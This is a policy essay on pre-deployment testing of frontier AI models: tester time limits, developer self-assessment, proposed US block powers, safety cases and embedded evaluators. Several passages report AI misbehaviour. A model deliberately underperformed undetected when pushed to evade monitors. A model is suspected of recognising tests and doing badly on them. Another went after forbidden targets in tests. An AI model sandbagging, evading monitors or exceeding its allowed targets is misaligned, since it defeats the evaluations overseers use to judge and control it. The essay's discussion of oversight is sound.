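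Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts. A person may become dependent on a chatbot over several months. A flaw that a model writes into a company's software may go unnoticed for years, and withdrawing the model doesn't remove it. Developers could keep a random group of users on the old model for longer and compare them with users of the new one, much as drug companies follow patients after approval. This could reveal gradual effects on users, but not effects that spread through society to both groups, such as an increase in false news.

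### How long outside testers get

Outside testers can look for the faults that a developer's own staff overlook, but they often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers have reported:

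| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | 8 days |

METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, which matches the EU figure, though its testing took three weeks. AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the EU figure. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The list also omits every model whose developer never disclosed the testing time, so the industry average could be higher or lower.

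Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It had received a first version of the model 12 days before launch and expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Declining to give a verdict is more helpful than reporting "no problems found" after a rushed test.

Even 20 business days would be too short for some methods. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had up to 39 sessions, which would take nearly eight weeks at one session per working day.

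Testers face other constraints besides time. According to Axios, they often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send, so they may be unable to run a large test in the days they have. One company that was asked to build a harder hacking test said it would have to buy details of unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. And because AI companies grant access voluntarily, testers have reason to stay on good terms with them.

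Developers could give testers early versions of a model during training and let them keep testing while only a few customers have access. An early version may behave differently from the released one, so testers would still have to repeat their most important checks on the final version. Findings from the limited release would come too late to protect the first customers, but developers could still use them to decide to withhold the model from everyone else.

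### When developers judge their own results

The developer usually knows its model better than any outsider, and a dangerous release could ruin its business. But it also loses money when it delays a release. Because it chooses the tests, decides which results count and writes the report, even honest mistakes can go unnoticed.

OpenAI has corrected some of its reports after release. Six days after Astra's launch, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Later in September, it revised Astra's scores on a health test because the original test was set up wrongly. OpenAI also gave two figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, 56% on 1 September and 48% in the launch announcement two days later. The figures may measure slightly different things, but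 outsiders can't rerun either test.

Outside evaluators sometimes disagree. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's broader biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did badly on them. Differences between the tests could also explain the results. If only one of these evaluators had tested the model, the person deciding on the release might have been much more confident than the evidence justified.

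### Drug-style approval and the power to block

If AI models were regulated like drugs, a developer would have to convince a regulator that its model was safe before releasing it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licences, independent testing and legal power to stop a model. Its main argument is that compensation works only for harms that someone can pay for afterwards, and no one could pay for a global catastrophe.

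American lawmakers have mostly discussed giving the government power to block a dangerous model, rather than making every developer ask permission. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want this power along with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also let the government halt dangerous models. A safety group criticized an earlier draft by the same representatives for doing too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

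Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

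Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions led to a halt in access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, and that access returned on 1 July. The draft would also override some state AI laws, a step Democrats have resisted in other bills. President Trump, whose administration has relied mainly on voluntary promises, has dismissed calls to slow AI development as coming from "negative forces".

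These systems differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is weak. If testers have three days and find nothing, a regulator with powers like a drug regulator's can refuse approval until they have tested more. Under Anthropic's draft, the release would go ahead because nobody could show an imminent risk. The draft therefore gives a developer less reason to allow thorough testing.

Drug-style approval has its own problems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a year-long review would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Supporters may welcome slower releases, but the regulator would still need a rule for deciding which updates need a new review, as the FAA has for modified aircraft. It would also need staff who can judge the evidence. A licence required only for public release would not prevent harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

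### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and offshore operators in Britain have to produce one, and AISI has promoted safety cases for AI. A system card reports many test results, but a safety case has to explain why those results are sufficient and which assumptions they depend on.

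For Astra, one such assumption would be that the model did its best in the tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra did so in its release tests, but a safety case would have to give evidence that it didn't, or show that the safeguards would work even if the model were more capable than its scores suggest.

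A safety case may turn into paperwork that defends a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A reviewer who looks for ways the argument could be wrong gives some protection against this, if they have enough time and access to the data.

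Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026 and committed his company to the idea. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model from its early training runs onwards, so they would depend less on the few days before release. They could also see how the model is used inside the company, where METR thinks serious harm can begin. METR's investigation of the break-in showed how much outsiders can learn from internal records, though the attack was over by then.

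The arrangement could make evaluators more dependent on the company, which controls what they see and can end the arrangement if it is voluntary. Evaluators also need someone to report dangers to. Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered evaluators would assess companies periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But if companies also choose who gets the next contract, an evaluator could still lose work by reporting unfavorable results.
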